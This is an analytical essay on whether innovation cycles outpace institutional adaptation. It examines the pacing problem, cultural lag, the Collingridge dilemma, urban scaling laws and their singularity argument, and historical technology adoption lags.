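# Are innovation cycles accelerating faster than institutions can adapt?

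## What would it mean for innovation to outpace institutions?

The pacing problem is the claim that, in the words of Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*). Lawyers, scientists and officials have made this complaint about nanotechnology, genetic testing, online privacy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A stronger version is that the gap is widening, because new technology arrives and spreads ever faster while legislatures, agencies and courts take as long as they always did, or longer.

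The stronger version compares two speeds, so testing it requires two measurements. One is the innovation cycle, the time between successive innovations of the same kind. The other is the response time, the time from a change in technology or its effects to an institutional action that changes what people must or can do. People who argue about the pacing problem often provide neither measurement and instead contrast a steep growth curve with a story about a slow court.

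### Three clocks for technology

Technology can be "fast" in at least three senses, and writers slide between them.

One measure of the pace of innovation is the number of years between major innovations, such as steam railways and electricity, or electricity and the computer. Historians who count different innovations as major will get different intervals.

Another measures the time from invention to wide use. Economists split this into the adoption lag, which is the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, and the intensity of use, which is how heavily the country then uses it. A country can have a short lag but low intensity if, for example, it imports its first tractors early but still ploughs mostly with oxen fifty years later.

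The last clock measures the interval between product generations, such as one phone and its replacement. In AI, this is the interval between one frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) and the next.

These intervals can change independently. A phone maker can release a new model every year for two decades in which no major innovation appears. So a statistic about product generations is no evidence about major innovations, or about how quickly either kind spreads.

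Different intervals also matter to different institutions. A safety body that tests every AI model before release has only the time between releases to do it. A labour ministry needs to know how fast employers are installing robots, and has little reason to track how many versions the manufacturer has issued. A legislature that writes one statute for a new class of technology has much longer, unless the technology spreads before the statute is ready.

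### What counts as a response

To respond to a new technology, an institution has to notice the change, decide what to do, and carry out the decision. The most usable recent definitions come from *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots and other machines that use AI to sense and act in the physical world.

Liu's observational lag is the time before a technology's deployment and effects become reliably visible. This lag can be long even when the machines themselves are easy to see. Suppose a warehouse buys mobile robots to carry goods while its workers keep picking and packing. The work has changed, but employment statistics stay the same because nobody loses a job. Standard robot statistics count machines per 10,000 manufacturing employees and don't record which tasks the machines took over.

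The institutional lag starts once someone has verified the signal and ends with what Liu calls a substantive response. Substantive responses include creating an enforceable duty, opening a formal regulatory or competition review, triggering a funded adjustment scheme, and delivering material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. This rule is valuable because a government can produce a statement in an afternoon, so counting statements would make almost any government look quick.

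Even so, Liu treats the institutional lag as over when a formal review opens, which is rather early because nobody's obligations have changed yet. The full response time also includes the review, the decision, and the wait until the decision applies. That wait can last years. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. Under the amended timetable that Liu sets out, the main requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for one group of systems and in August 2028 for another, roughly three and a half to four years after adoption.

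Liu adds a distributive lag, the time before support reaches the workers or regions that a technology has hurt, and warns that looking only at response speed can mislead. A ministry may respond promptly to every deployment it hears about but hear about only a few.

The paper's definitions are useful whether or not its forecast comes true, but it doesn't measure any of these lags. Liu uses late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany only as illustrations, and war, repression and fiscal trouble caused much of the damage in those cases. Liu also concedes that general-purpose robots are still mostly in research, pilots or early commercial use.

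Some of these delays come from staffing or procedure. Others may have a lower limit that more money, staff, political will or computing cannot remove. For example, if an illness takes ten years to appear, an agency cannot observe it after two.

### An invented example

Suppose an agency must write a new rule for each generation of a product. The agency starts work when a generation reaches the market, and the rule lapses when the next generation replaces that one. The table shows five generations in two scenarios. In the first, the agency always takes four years to write a rule while the product cycle shortens. In the second, the product cycle stays at ten years while the agency slows down.

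| Generation | Shortening cycle: cycle / response time | Share of the cycle with a rule in force | Slowing agency: cycle / response time | Share of the cycle with a rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years / 4 years | 60% | 10 years / 4 years | 60% |
| 2 | 8 years / 4 years | 50% | 10 years / 6 years | 40% |
| 3 | 6 years / 4 years | 33% | 10 years / 8 years | 20% |
| 4 | 4 years / 4 years | 0% | 10 years / 10 years | 0% |
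| 5 | 2 years / 4 years | 0%, rule two years too late | 10 years / 12 years | 0%, rule two years too late |

If an agency takes time R to respond to a product generation that lasts time T, its rules cover 1 − R/T of that generation's life, or none of it once R reaches T. Coverage can fall to zero because product cycles shorten while the agency responds as quickly as before, or because the agency slows down while cycles stay the same length. In either case, the agency ends up writing rules for products that have left the market. Observing a single generation would not show which change had occurred, though the two call for quite different remedies.

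An institution can also be behind without falling further behind. Suppose a new generation of a product appears every two years and an agency takes four years to write a rule for each one. If the agency can work on several rules at once, it stays two generations behind, which is bad but stable. If it can write only one rule at a time, a backlog grows. After twenty years, ten generations have appeared and the agency has finished five rules, the last of them for a product that came out twelve years earlier.

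This argument holds only if each generation of a technology needs its own rule, and often an existing rule still works. A speed limit, for example, applies to next year's cars without amendment. When a rule addresses something that stays constant across generations, the agency faces the delay of writing it only once, so a shorter product cycle makes little difference.

### Cultural lag, the control dilemma and the pacing problem

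The American sociologist William F. Ogburn set out an early version of the idea in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1922). He separated material culture (machines, buildings, raw materials) from the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to it. A cultural lag occurs when material culture changes first and the adjustment comes late.

Ogburn's fullest evidence concerned industrial accidents in the United States. Under common law, an injured worker had to sue, and the employer could avoid liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk, been careless, or been hurt through a fellow worker's fault. This was tolerable when people worked with hand tools, but much less so in mills and on railways. Ogburn applied a later accident rate to the 3.5 million men in industrial occupations in 1870 and estimated about 3,500 deaths that year. On this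 basis, he judged that the country needed automatic compensation for injured workers by some point between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states had such laws only by about 1915, a lag of around half a century.

The end date is clear, but the start date depends on a judgement about when the law *ought* to have changed, which Ogburn admitted was hard to determine. Counting from 1884, when Germany already had a compensation scheme, gives a lag of about thirty years instead of fifty. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the concept's reception, records that critics attacked cultural lag as subjective. It attributes the concept's long popularity to the fact that social scientists could use it to take sides while appearing only to measure.

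Ogburn's example of one long lag cannot show that lags are growing, and the pace of invention was not the obvious cause of this one. Courts struck down early compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York on constitutional grounds, and Ogburn thought that workers would have won compensation sooner if they had not needed the consent of classes who ran none of the risk.

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a different problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still redirect it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, firms, users and other technologies depend on it, and "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Waiting for evidence therefore makes the eventual response slower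 and more expensive to carry out.

Collingridge drew on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the automobile. Genus and Stirling also cite his studies of system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Several of these are slow technologies, with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Those features made mistakes expensive to undo. The dilemma would therefore persist even if innovation never accelerated. Collingridge mostly advised choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply and keeping alternatives open.

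Regulation has since worked better than the strongest form of the dilemma would predict. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that rules often trailed new products and then caught up, usually because a new technology can do harm in a familiar way. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that regulators know how to limit. One estimate in the article puts annual US deaths from coal-fired power at 23,600 in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls had tightened. The article acknowledges that catching up is good enough only if nothing irreversible happens in the meantime. It also lists harder cases, including new causes of harm, risks that depend on how people react to a technology, and capabilities too broad to define well. General-purpose AI looks more like these cases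 than like a new engine.

Marchant (2011) states the full claim about pace in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, arguing that technology is accelerating while legal frameworks assume a static world and legal institutions are slowing down. The claim that institutions are slowing down relies on ossification, the thesis that courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements to US rulemaking that it has become very slow.

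The evidence for acceleration is weaker than it looks. Marchant cites Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. But a quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially without its cycle getting any shorter, and Gordon Moore lengthened the interval from 12 months to between 18 and 24. Marchant also reports that internet hosts rose from 213 in 1981 to more than 541 million in 2008. This shows rapid spread, but Marchant gives no older technology for comparison. Patent filings grew by about 2% a year between 1883 and 1959 and by 7% between 2004 and 2005, but this compares a 76-year average with a single year.

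Marchant's best legal example is the Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision that barred any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon learned that about half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts refused to let them, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. In the Microsoft antitrust litigation, another of Marchant's examples, an appeals court had to judge six-year-old conduct in an industry where, it remarked, six years "seems like an eternity". In a third example, Congress tied clean-air deadlines to an ozone standard that the Environmental Protection Agency then revised in 1997. This example fits poorly because another regulation, rather than an innovation, overtook the statute.

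Marchant calls such examples anecdotal, acknowledges that scholars dispute the extent and causes of ossification, and gives cases that point the other way, such as courts ruling on silicone breast implants before adequate safety data existed. The chapter also quotes many specialists who believe the law is trailing their field. Their agreement is some evidence, but they know the unsolved problems of their own field best, and few compare their field today with an earlier period.

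### What would count for and against the claim

The claim that innovation is outpacing institutions requires evidence that the lag between them is growing. In the foreword to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the philosopher Peter French writes that ethics and law have typically lagged far behind technological change. If that is true, a lag today is normal and doesn't by itself support the claim.

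The best evidence that innovation is outpacing institutions would be two series of dates from the same field, one for innovations of a single kind and one for the responses of the institution that oversees them. They would show response times growing relative to the innovation cycle over several decades. A growing backlog of rules waiting to be written would also support the claim, as would a rising share of rules that take effect after what they regulate has left the market. Evidence that comparable rules take longer to make than they once did would support it even if the pace of innovation had stayed the same.

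Innovation cycles that are constant or lengthening would count against the claim that innovation is outpacing institutions. So would institutional response times that have shortened in step with innovation cycles, rules that work across many product generations without amendment, and harms that keep falling while the technology changes.

Two errors can make a trend appear where none exists. The first is comparing the months between AI models with the years a statute takes, which is fair only if each model needs a new statute. The second is leaving out unfinished cases. A technology invented ten years ago can enter a table of adoption lags only if it spread within ten years, so recent technologies look fast partly because the slow ones are still missing. Similarly, the rules that agencies began recently and have already finished are the quick ones, so counting only finished rules makes agencies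 look faster than they are.

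## Do urban scaling laws show that innovation must keep accelerating?

The best-known theoretical argument that innovation cycles must keep shortening comes from the study of cities. In *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007) measured how wages, patents, roads and other quantities vary with a city's population. They used the results in an equation for growth and deduced that a growing city needs major innovations at ever shorter intervals. Geoffrey West, a theoretical physicist at the Santa Fe Institute and one of the paper's five authors, has since brought the argument to a much wider audience.

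The innovation cycles here are those of major innovations, which change how a whole city lives. The paper also concludes that institutions must "adapt at a continually accelerating rate" to avoid stagnation or crisis. The claim that innovation is outrunning institutions rests partly on innovation accelerating. If the derivation is sound, that part follows from mathematics and doesn't require dating inventions.

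### What the city data show

Urban scaling laws are power laws of the form Y = Y0 N^β, where N is a city's population, Y is the city's total of something (wages, patents, kilometres of cable), and Y0 is a constant that sets the general level. The scaling exponent β determines how Y varies with N. When β is 1, a city with twice the people has twice the total. When β is above 1 (superlinear scaling), the larger city has more per person, and when β is below 1 (sublinear scaling), it has less.

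Bettencourt and colleagues gathered figures for American, European and Chinese cities, mostly from the years around 2000. They treated an urban core and the districts from which people commute to it as one city. The last column below uses some of their exponents to compare a city with one twice its size.

| Quantity | Cities and year | β | Amount per person in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
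| Private research and development jobs | 266 US, 2002 | 1.34 | 27% more |
| New patents | 331 US, 2001 | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Serious crimes | 287 US, 2003 | 1.16 | 12% more |
| GDP | 295 Chinese, 2002 | 1.15 | 11% more |
| Total wages | 361 US, 2002 | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Total housing | 316 US, 1990 | 1.00 | the same |
| Road surface | 29 German, 2002 | 0.83 | 11% less |
| Petrol stations | 318 US, 2001 | 0.77 | 15% less |

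Scaling exponents for infrastructure cluster around 0.8, because people in dense places share pipes and roads. Exponents are about 1 for things each person needs one of, such as a dwelling or a job, and mostly between 1.1 and 1.3 for things that depend on people meeting, including crime and disease. The estimates vary in precision. The 95% confidence interval is 1.09 to 1.13 for US wages, but 1.09 to 1.46 for GDP in European cities.

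The paper also predicts that the pace of social life rises with city size, as N^(β−1). Pedestrians walk about 6% faster with each doubling of a city's population, an exponent of 0.09. In animals, the pace of life slows as body size increases. Energy use rises only as the three-quarter power of body mass, so an elephant's heart beats more slowly than a mouse's.

All of this evidence is cross-sectional, meaning it compares many cities at one date. Fast walking in a large city is not evidence that its residents walk faster than they did fifty years ago.

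### How the growth equation reaches infinity

To get from these comparisons to a claim about time, Bettencourt and colleagues treat Y as the resources a city has to spend. The city spends R per person per year on upkeep and E on each additional person. Its budget is therefore Y = RN + E(dN/dt), where dN/dt is the rate of population growth. Substituting the power law for Y gives the growth equation:

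dN/dt = (Y0/E) N^β − (R/E) N

On the right side of the equation, the first term is income and the second is upkeep. The exponent determines which becomes larger as the city grows.

If β is below 1, upkeep eventually catches up with income. The population follows an S-shaped curve and levels off at (Y0/R)^(1/(1−β)), much as an animal stops growing at maturity. If β equals 1, income and upkeep stay in proportion and the city grows exponentially at a constant rate, (Y0 − R)/E.

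If β is above 1, income pulls away from upkeep. A city that starts with more than (R/Y0)^(1/(β−1)) people grows faster than exponentially, while a smaller one can't cover its upkeep and shrinks. (The paper's main text prints this condition with the inequality reversed, but the growth equation settles which way it goes.)

Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date, which sounds stranger than it is. Leave upkeep aside and let β be 1.1. Each doubling of the population then takes about 7% less time than the one before. An endless series of steps that shrink by a fixed proportion has a finite total length, so infinitely many doublings fit into about fifteen times the length of the first. With upkeep included, the time to the singularity is

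tc = −[E/((β−1)R)] × ln(1 − (R/Y0) N(0)^(1−β))

where N(0) is the population at the start.

A finite-time singularity of this sort shows only that the equation must fail before the date arrives. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that resources run short first, and that the city stagnates and then collapses unless a major innovation changes its circumstances and starts a new cycle of growth. The new cycle has its own singularity, so the city needs another innovation before that date. The time to the singularity, tc, falls roughly as N^(1−β), where N is the population at the start of the cycle. Each cycle starts with a larger population, so each innovation has to come after a shorter interval than the last.

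### How much shorter the intervals get

The paper simplifies the formula to tc ≈ [E/((β−1)R)] × N(0)^(1−β). The ratio E/R is the number of years of upkeep needed to add one productive person, which the paper estimates at about 20 years. With β at 1.1, the fraction in brackets is 20/0.1, or 200 years. For a city of one million, N^(−0.1) is about 0.25, so the singularity is about 50 years away, and the next major innovation has to arrive before then.

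If the city grows tenfold, the interval falls from 50 years to about 40. The city would have to grow 1,024-fold to halve the interval. At this exponent, the interval does shorten, but so slowly that the change could easily go unnoticed over a century of urban growth.

A slightly higher exponent changes the picture completely:

| β | Where the exponent comes from | Interval at 1 million people | Interval at 10 million people |
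|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | The paper's worked example | 50 years | 40 years |
| 1.12 | US wages | 32 years | 24 years |
| 1.15 | Chinese GDP | 17 years | 12 years |
| 1.20 | The paper's round figure for wealth and innovation | 6 years | 4 years |
| 1.27 | US patents | 2 years | 1 year |

The derivation doesn't specify which row to use. The growth equation has a single Y for "resources", but the data contain many superlinear quantities with different exponents. Wages or GDP seem the natural choice, since patents can't directly pay for a city's upkeep. Even the choice between those two changes the interval by a factor of nearly two.

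According to the Santa Fe Institute, West said at a conference around the time world population passed seven billion that continued growth would eventually require the equivalent of an industrial revolution every year. Under the simplified formula, an interval of one year requires a population of ten billion if β is 1.2, about 150 trillion if β is 1.15 (the figure West usually gives for cities), and roughly 10^23 if β is 1.1.

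The simplification relies on an unstated assumption. When the term inside the logarithm is small, the exact formula reduces to [E/((β−1)Y0)] × N(0)^(1−β), with Y0 where the paper prints R. The two versions agree only if R equals Y0, meaning that a person living entirely alone produces exactly enough to live on. On that assumption, a city of a million with β at 1.1 produces four times its upkeep. With those numbers, the growth equation gives a growth rate of 15% a year, which hardly any city of that size sustains.

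For the city to grow at a believable 2% a year, R/Y0 must be about 2.8, and the exact formula then puts the singularity 250 years away. Growth of 1% a year, also believable, puts it about 360 years away. So the paper's "few decades", which give the argument much of its urgency, depend on a value of R/Y0 that nobody measured and that implies an implausible city.

The paper also has no theory of how the innovations behind resets change the parameters of its growth equation. In that equation, a city's future depends only on its present population and on E, R, Y0 and β. If an innovation leaves these four parameters unchanged, the city stays on the old curve, heading for the old date. An innovation must therefore change at least one of them to start a new cycle. Bettencourt and colleagues accept this, writing that a reset changes the parameters as well as the starting population. But the length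 of the next cycle then depends on the new parameters too, and the paper can't derive them from the innovation.

The omission matters because the predicted shortening is slight. Suppose more years in education raise E/R from 20 years to 25. With β at 1.1, that alone cancels the effect of tenfold growth, and the interval stays at 50 years.

### "Must accelerate" and "is accelerating"

Even a flawless derivation would show only that major innovations must come faster if growth is to continue. It would not show that they are coming faster. Growth may also slow or stop in a city, which the theory allows.

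The academic papers include this condition. In *Why are large cities faster?*, Bettencourt, Lobo and West (2008) write that growth "may proceed in cycles" that get shorter as population rises, and estimate that the cycles are now shorter than a human lifetime. West also included the condition in a Singapore lecture, which the Centre for Liveable Cities reported in *Growth, Innovation, Economies of Scale and the Pace of Life* (2016). He said that anyone who wants open-ended growth has to "reset the clock" with innovations on the scale of iron, the Industrial Revolution or the computer, and that the time between them gets shorter. On the podcast The Great Simplification, West added that innovation only postpones the problem, and that the quickening pace ends in "a socioeconomic heart attack".

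By March 2026, the conditional claim had become closer to a description of the present. *The Scaling Laws That Govern Everything, Including Companies* (Hinssen, 2026) reports that West believes people may be at or near the limit of their ability to adapt, and that he wonders whether current political turmoil is an early sign of it. He may be right, but the scaling exponents are not evidence for this, because they don't measure how fast people or institutions adapt and so can't show how near a limit anyone is.

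The 2007 paper offers some evidence, mainly from New York, that the predicted cycles have occurred. The city's population has grown in spurts, with periods of faster-than-exponential growth separated by short slowdowns. The paper estimates tc for each spurt and plots it against the population when the spurt began. Spurts that began with a larger population had a shorter tc, and the formula fitted well with β at 1.09.

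The evidence comes from one city, New York, between about 1780 and 2004. Only a few cycles lasting several decades fit into that period, so the curve is fitted to only a few points. Where each growth spurt begins and ends is also a matter of judgment. The paper doesn't match the spurts to particular innovations, and New York's growth had other causes, including immigration, which rose and fell with events in Europe and changes in American law. The fit is consistent with the theory, but it is hardly evidence for it over several rival theories.

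### A singularity with a date

Records of the world's population go back much further, and Bettencourt and colleagues cite them as consistent with their accelerating cycles. The most famous finite-time singularity in social science also comes from population growth. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years.

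They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, the last of them for 1958. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* gives the formula in its simplest form as N = C/(t0 − t), where t is the year, C is a constant and t0 is 2026.87. On this curve, each doubling takes half the time remaining until t0. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doubling was due in about 33 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

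The prediction was partly a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) points out that von Foerster didn't expect the singularity. He thought that social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat" and hold the population down.

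Growth did slow. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, dates the change to the 1960s, almost as soon as the paper came out. But Shendruk finds that the curve held until the 1990s, and the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still ahead of the formula's schedule.

These facts are consistent because the size of the population and its growth rate are different measures. The formula required growth of about 1.5% a year in 1960 and about 3% by 1994. In the 1960s, actual growth was faster than required, so the population moved ahead of the curve. The growth rate then fell while the required rate doubled, but the curve took decades to catch up. A singularity curve can therefore match a series long after the process that justified it has stopped. Curves with different singularity dates can also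 fit the same data. *End of the world in 2026?*, which lets readers adjust the curve, reports that a singularity around 2100 also gives a reasonably good fit.

This record supports the argument about cities less than the citation suggests. Von Foerster's curve corresponds to growth roughly proportional to the square of the population, so β is about 2, while city exponents lie between 1.1 and 1.3. Both imply faster-than-exponential growth, but they don't come from the same law. West conceded on The Great Simplification that how scaling applies to the global economy is still "work in progress".

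The way the world escaped its singularity also fits the theory poorly. The growth equation turns every surplus into more people, so for a city with β above 1 it allows only runaway growth or decline. But as incomes rose, people had fewer children, and the world's population growth has so far slowed without a collapse. Keeping the population finite did not require a series of ever-faster innovations.

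West told Hinssen that falling populations may come to dwarf every other transformation, because the modern economy was built on the assumption of an expanding population and nobody has a model for what happens without one. If the population N stops rising, N^(1−β) stops falling, and the 2007 theory no longer gives any reason for the intervals to shrink.

A defender could fairly reply that people care about growth in wealth, which continues, but this argument needs a new derivation because the paper's is about the number of inhabitants. One possible route is Alexander's suggestion that AI could revive an older cycle, in which more people meant more inventors and more inventions could feed more people. AI might do this by turning money into researchers without a larger population.

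### Comparing cities and following one city

The most researched objection is that Bettencourt and colleagues measured β by comparing different cities at one date, then used it in an equation that follows a single city through time. This assumes that a city of one million that grows to ten million will resemble a city that already has ten million.

A hypothetical example shows what can go wrong. A town of 100,000 people has average wages of $30,000, and a city of a million has average wages of $40,000. Total wages are $3 billion and $40 billion, so comparing the two places gives an exponent of 1.12, the same as in the real US data. But if the city pays more because it has a port and a stock exchange, and newcomers to either place earn the local average, then each place has an exponent of 1 over time. With that exponent, the growth equation gives ordinary exponential growth and no singularity.

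Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, turn this worry into an exact formula. They describe each city by its own line on a logarithmic plot, with a level α and a slope β, the latter being the city's longitudinal exponent (the one found by following that city through time). With x as the logarithm of population, the exponent across all cities at a given date is

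β(cross-sectional) = average β + Cov(x, α)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (β − average β)x)/Var(x)

The term with α measures whether larger cities have higher or lower baseline levels. The last term captures differences in slope between cities and how those differences relate to size. In the invented example, the average slope is 1, the port and the stock exchange add 0.12 through the levels, and the last term is zero. The cross-sectional exponent describes the path of a typical city only if the two covariance terms are both zero or cancel out.

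Scaling laws measured across cities at a single date don't necessarily describe how individual cities grow. Marquis and Barthelemy followed the built-up area of 19 cities and found that it grew roughly in proportion to population in each one, sometimes with a change of slope. Comparing the same cities at a single date gave exponents of 0.5 to 0.7. If those exponents described growth, the cities would have become much denser as they grew, but they had not.

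Wages are more directly relevant to the innovation argument. Across 363 US metropolitan areas, the exponent relating wages to population was 1.13 in 2006, and it barely changed between 1969 and 2015. Within individual cities over time, the average exponent was between 4 and 5.

Other countries show the same gap. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) covers 275 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016. The exponent for GDP averaged 1.14 across cities and 3.18 within individual cities over time. For built-up area, the exponent was below 1 across cities, at about 0.89, but above 1 within them, averaging 1.17 excluding extreme values. With those values included, the exponents of individual cities ranged from −6 to more than 13. *Scaling trajectories of cities* (Keuschnigg, 2019) found that wages in Sweden rose much more steeply with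 population over time than they did from smaller cities to larger ones.

The higher exponents aren't evidence of faster acceleration. With β at 4, the simplified formula puts the singularity for a city of a million people less than a billionth of a second away. This result is absurd because a within-city exponent of 4 reflects the effect of size only slightly, if at all. Wages rise over time for many reasons, and regressing a city's wages on its population attributes the whole increase to population.

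The supplement to Marquis and Barthelemy's paper gives a rule of thumb for steady growth. To estimate the within-city exponent, it divides the growth rate of the general level, Y0, by the growth rate of the city's population, then adds the cross-sectional exponent, 1.13. If wages everywhere rise by 3% a year for reasons unrelated to size and a city's population grows by 1% a year, its exponent is 3 + 1.13, or about 4.1. If its population grows by only 0.1% a year, the exponent is about 31.

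Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues (2020) give the scaling school's main reply in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time*. They argue that exponents measured over time mix the effect of size with growth that would have happened anyway, and that these exponents go to infinity when a city's population stops changing. Comparing cities at one date avoids both problems, so they consider it the better measure of the effect of size. Bettencourt says in *'Rosetta stone' for urban scaling makes sense of how cities change* (Marshall, 2020) that time and population size "need to be treated separately because they express different phenomena".

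*On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities* (Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues, 2019) gives this reply some support. It followed 5,507 Brazilian municipalities from 1998 to 2014. The GDP exponents of individual municipalities were well above the cross-sectional exponent of about 1.05, but they clustered around it after the researchers removed the growth common to the whole country. The uncorrected exponents were also closer to it in places that had grown quickly, although only 13 places had more than quadrupled in population. The correction failed for the length of water networks, where the uncorrected average was closer to the cross-sectional exponent for that measure.

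Marquis and Barthelemy are not persuaded by this kind of correction. Discussing another study that uses it, they object that the agreement appears only after dividing by a quantity that describes the whole system of cities, so the agreement can't be a property of any one city's growth. They also disagree with Bettencourt and colleagues, who treat the pattern across cities as fundamental. Marquis and Barthelemy instead treat each city's path as fundamental and the pattern across cities as a statistical by-product of those paths.

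On balance, scaling researchers have a good case that cross-sectional exponents reflect a real effect of size. *Analyzing urban scaling laws in the United States over 115 years*, which covers 857 metropolitan areas from 1900 to 2015, found infrastructure exponents close to the theoretical values for more than a century, with some unexpected variation between regions. But this doesn't show that innovation must keep accelerating. If time and size need separate treatment, then an equation that predicts a city's future from its size alone, with Y0 held constant, leaves out most of what happens.

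In a US city whose total wages have scaled with its population at an exponent of 4.5 over time, population growth accounts for only a quarter of the rise in wages, measured in logarithms, even if the cross-sectional exponent of 1.13 is purely an effect of size. The excess over simple proportion, the 0.13 that produces the singularity, accounts for about 3% of the rise.

The 0.13 is also hard to measure precisely. Xu and colleagues and Marquis and Barthelemy note that exponents change depending on where researchers draw a city's boundary. The interval between innovations depends heavily on the exponent's second decimal place. With Brazil's exponent of 1.05, the simplified formula gives an interval of 200 years for a city of a million people.

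The remaining three quarters of the rise in wages comes from the upward drift of Y0, which the growth equation holds fixed within each cycle. New technology that spreads from city to city would raise Y0, but so would better schooling, more capital and other things that raise pay. None of these studies tests whether Y0 is rising faster over time, and none dates any innovations, so finding out whether major innovations arrive at shorter intervals requires direct counts of inventions.

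## Are new technologies adopted faster than old ones were?

Lawmakers and regulators have nothing to respond to until people use a technology. Even with inventions arriving at a steady rate, institutions could fall behind if each invention spread faster than the last. Economists have estimated the time from invention to use for technologies as different as cotton spindles and 4G. They find that new technologies reach countries sooner after invention than old ones did. But this lag has shrunk quite slowly in rich countries, and how early a technology arrives is a poor guide to how much people then use it.

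### The S-shaped curve

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches studied how American farmers took up hybrid corn. The share of corn land planted with the new seed rose slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), describe this S-shape with a logistic function. In simpler notation, it is

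share of adopters at time t = L / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where L is the ceiling, b sets the speed and a places the curve on the calendar. Adoption grows fastest at t = −a/b, when it has reached half its ceiling. It takes 4.4/b years to climb from 10% of the ceiling to 90%, so with b at 0.5 the climb takes about nine years.

Some economists explain the S-shaped adoption curve by learning. People hear about a technology from its users, so adoption is slow at first, when there are few users, and slows again when few non-users remain. Others point out that potential adopters differ. A large firm can justify a machine at a price that a small one can't, so falling prices bring in a few buyers, then many more, then the last few. Under either explanation a slow start is normal, so a technology with 3% of its market after five years may be failing or about to take off.

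The curve measures how many adopters there are, but not how much each one uses the technology. A house with a single light bulb and a house with electric heating both count as having electricity. Measures of use, such as kilowatt-hours or the number of machines, have no natural ceiling, and Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic shape does not fit them.

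### Separating arrival from depth

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) developed a method that separates how late a technology arrived in a country from how much the country uses it. The method measures the amount of the technology relative to national income, such as telephone lines per dollar of GDP, and plots its logarithm over time. The curves for different countries have much the same shape, but some sit further to the right because the technology arrived later. Others sit lower because the country uses the technology less, even after allowing for income.

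Stripped of its controls, the equation is

ln(use) = intensity + trend × t + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag, and t − τ − D is therefore the number of years since the technology arrived. The last term gives the curve its bend. Going from one year after arrival to two adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while going from year 50 to year 51 adds only 0.02. A curve that is still bending sharply must belong to a country that adopted recently, so the bend reveals the arrival date and the height reveals the intensity of use.

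*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) compares adoption lags for older and newer technologies. Indonesia lagged Britain by 131 years in adopting steam and motor ships, while Vietnam lagged America by only 11 years in adopting personal computers. But the gap in use was larger for computers. Relative to income, Britain had about two and a half times as much shipping as Indonesia (a gap of 0.9 in natural logarithms), and America had about five times as many computers as Vietnam (a gap of 1.6).

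The method assumes that the bend has the same form in every country. When Comin and Mestieri let it vary by country in the final version of that paper, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), they could not reject a common form in 94% of cases.

These studies thus infer adoption lags from the shape of a curve, not from records of when the first tractor, for example, arrived in a country. Since the invention date τ and the lag D affect the curve's bend only through their sum, the data can identify only the arrival date. Moving a technology's invention date back ten years therefore lengthens each of its estimated lags by ten years.

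### Two centuries of adoption lags

Fink and colleagues applied this method to 31 technologies invented between 1779 and 2009, in 139 countries. They kept Comin and Mestieri's 25 technologies and added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They found a mean lag of 41 years across all usable estimates. Comin and Hobijn had found a mean of 45 years for 15 technologies, and Comin and Mestieri had found 42 years for 25. The studies share much of their data, so their similar results don't independently confirm one another.

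| Technology | Invention date used | Countries with a usable estimate | Mean adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 25 | 117 years |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 32 | 78 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 73 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 60 | 39 years |
| Synthetic fibre | 1924 | 46 | 37 years |
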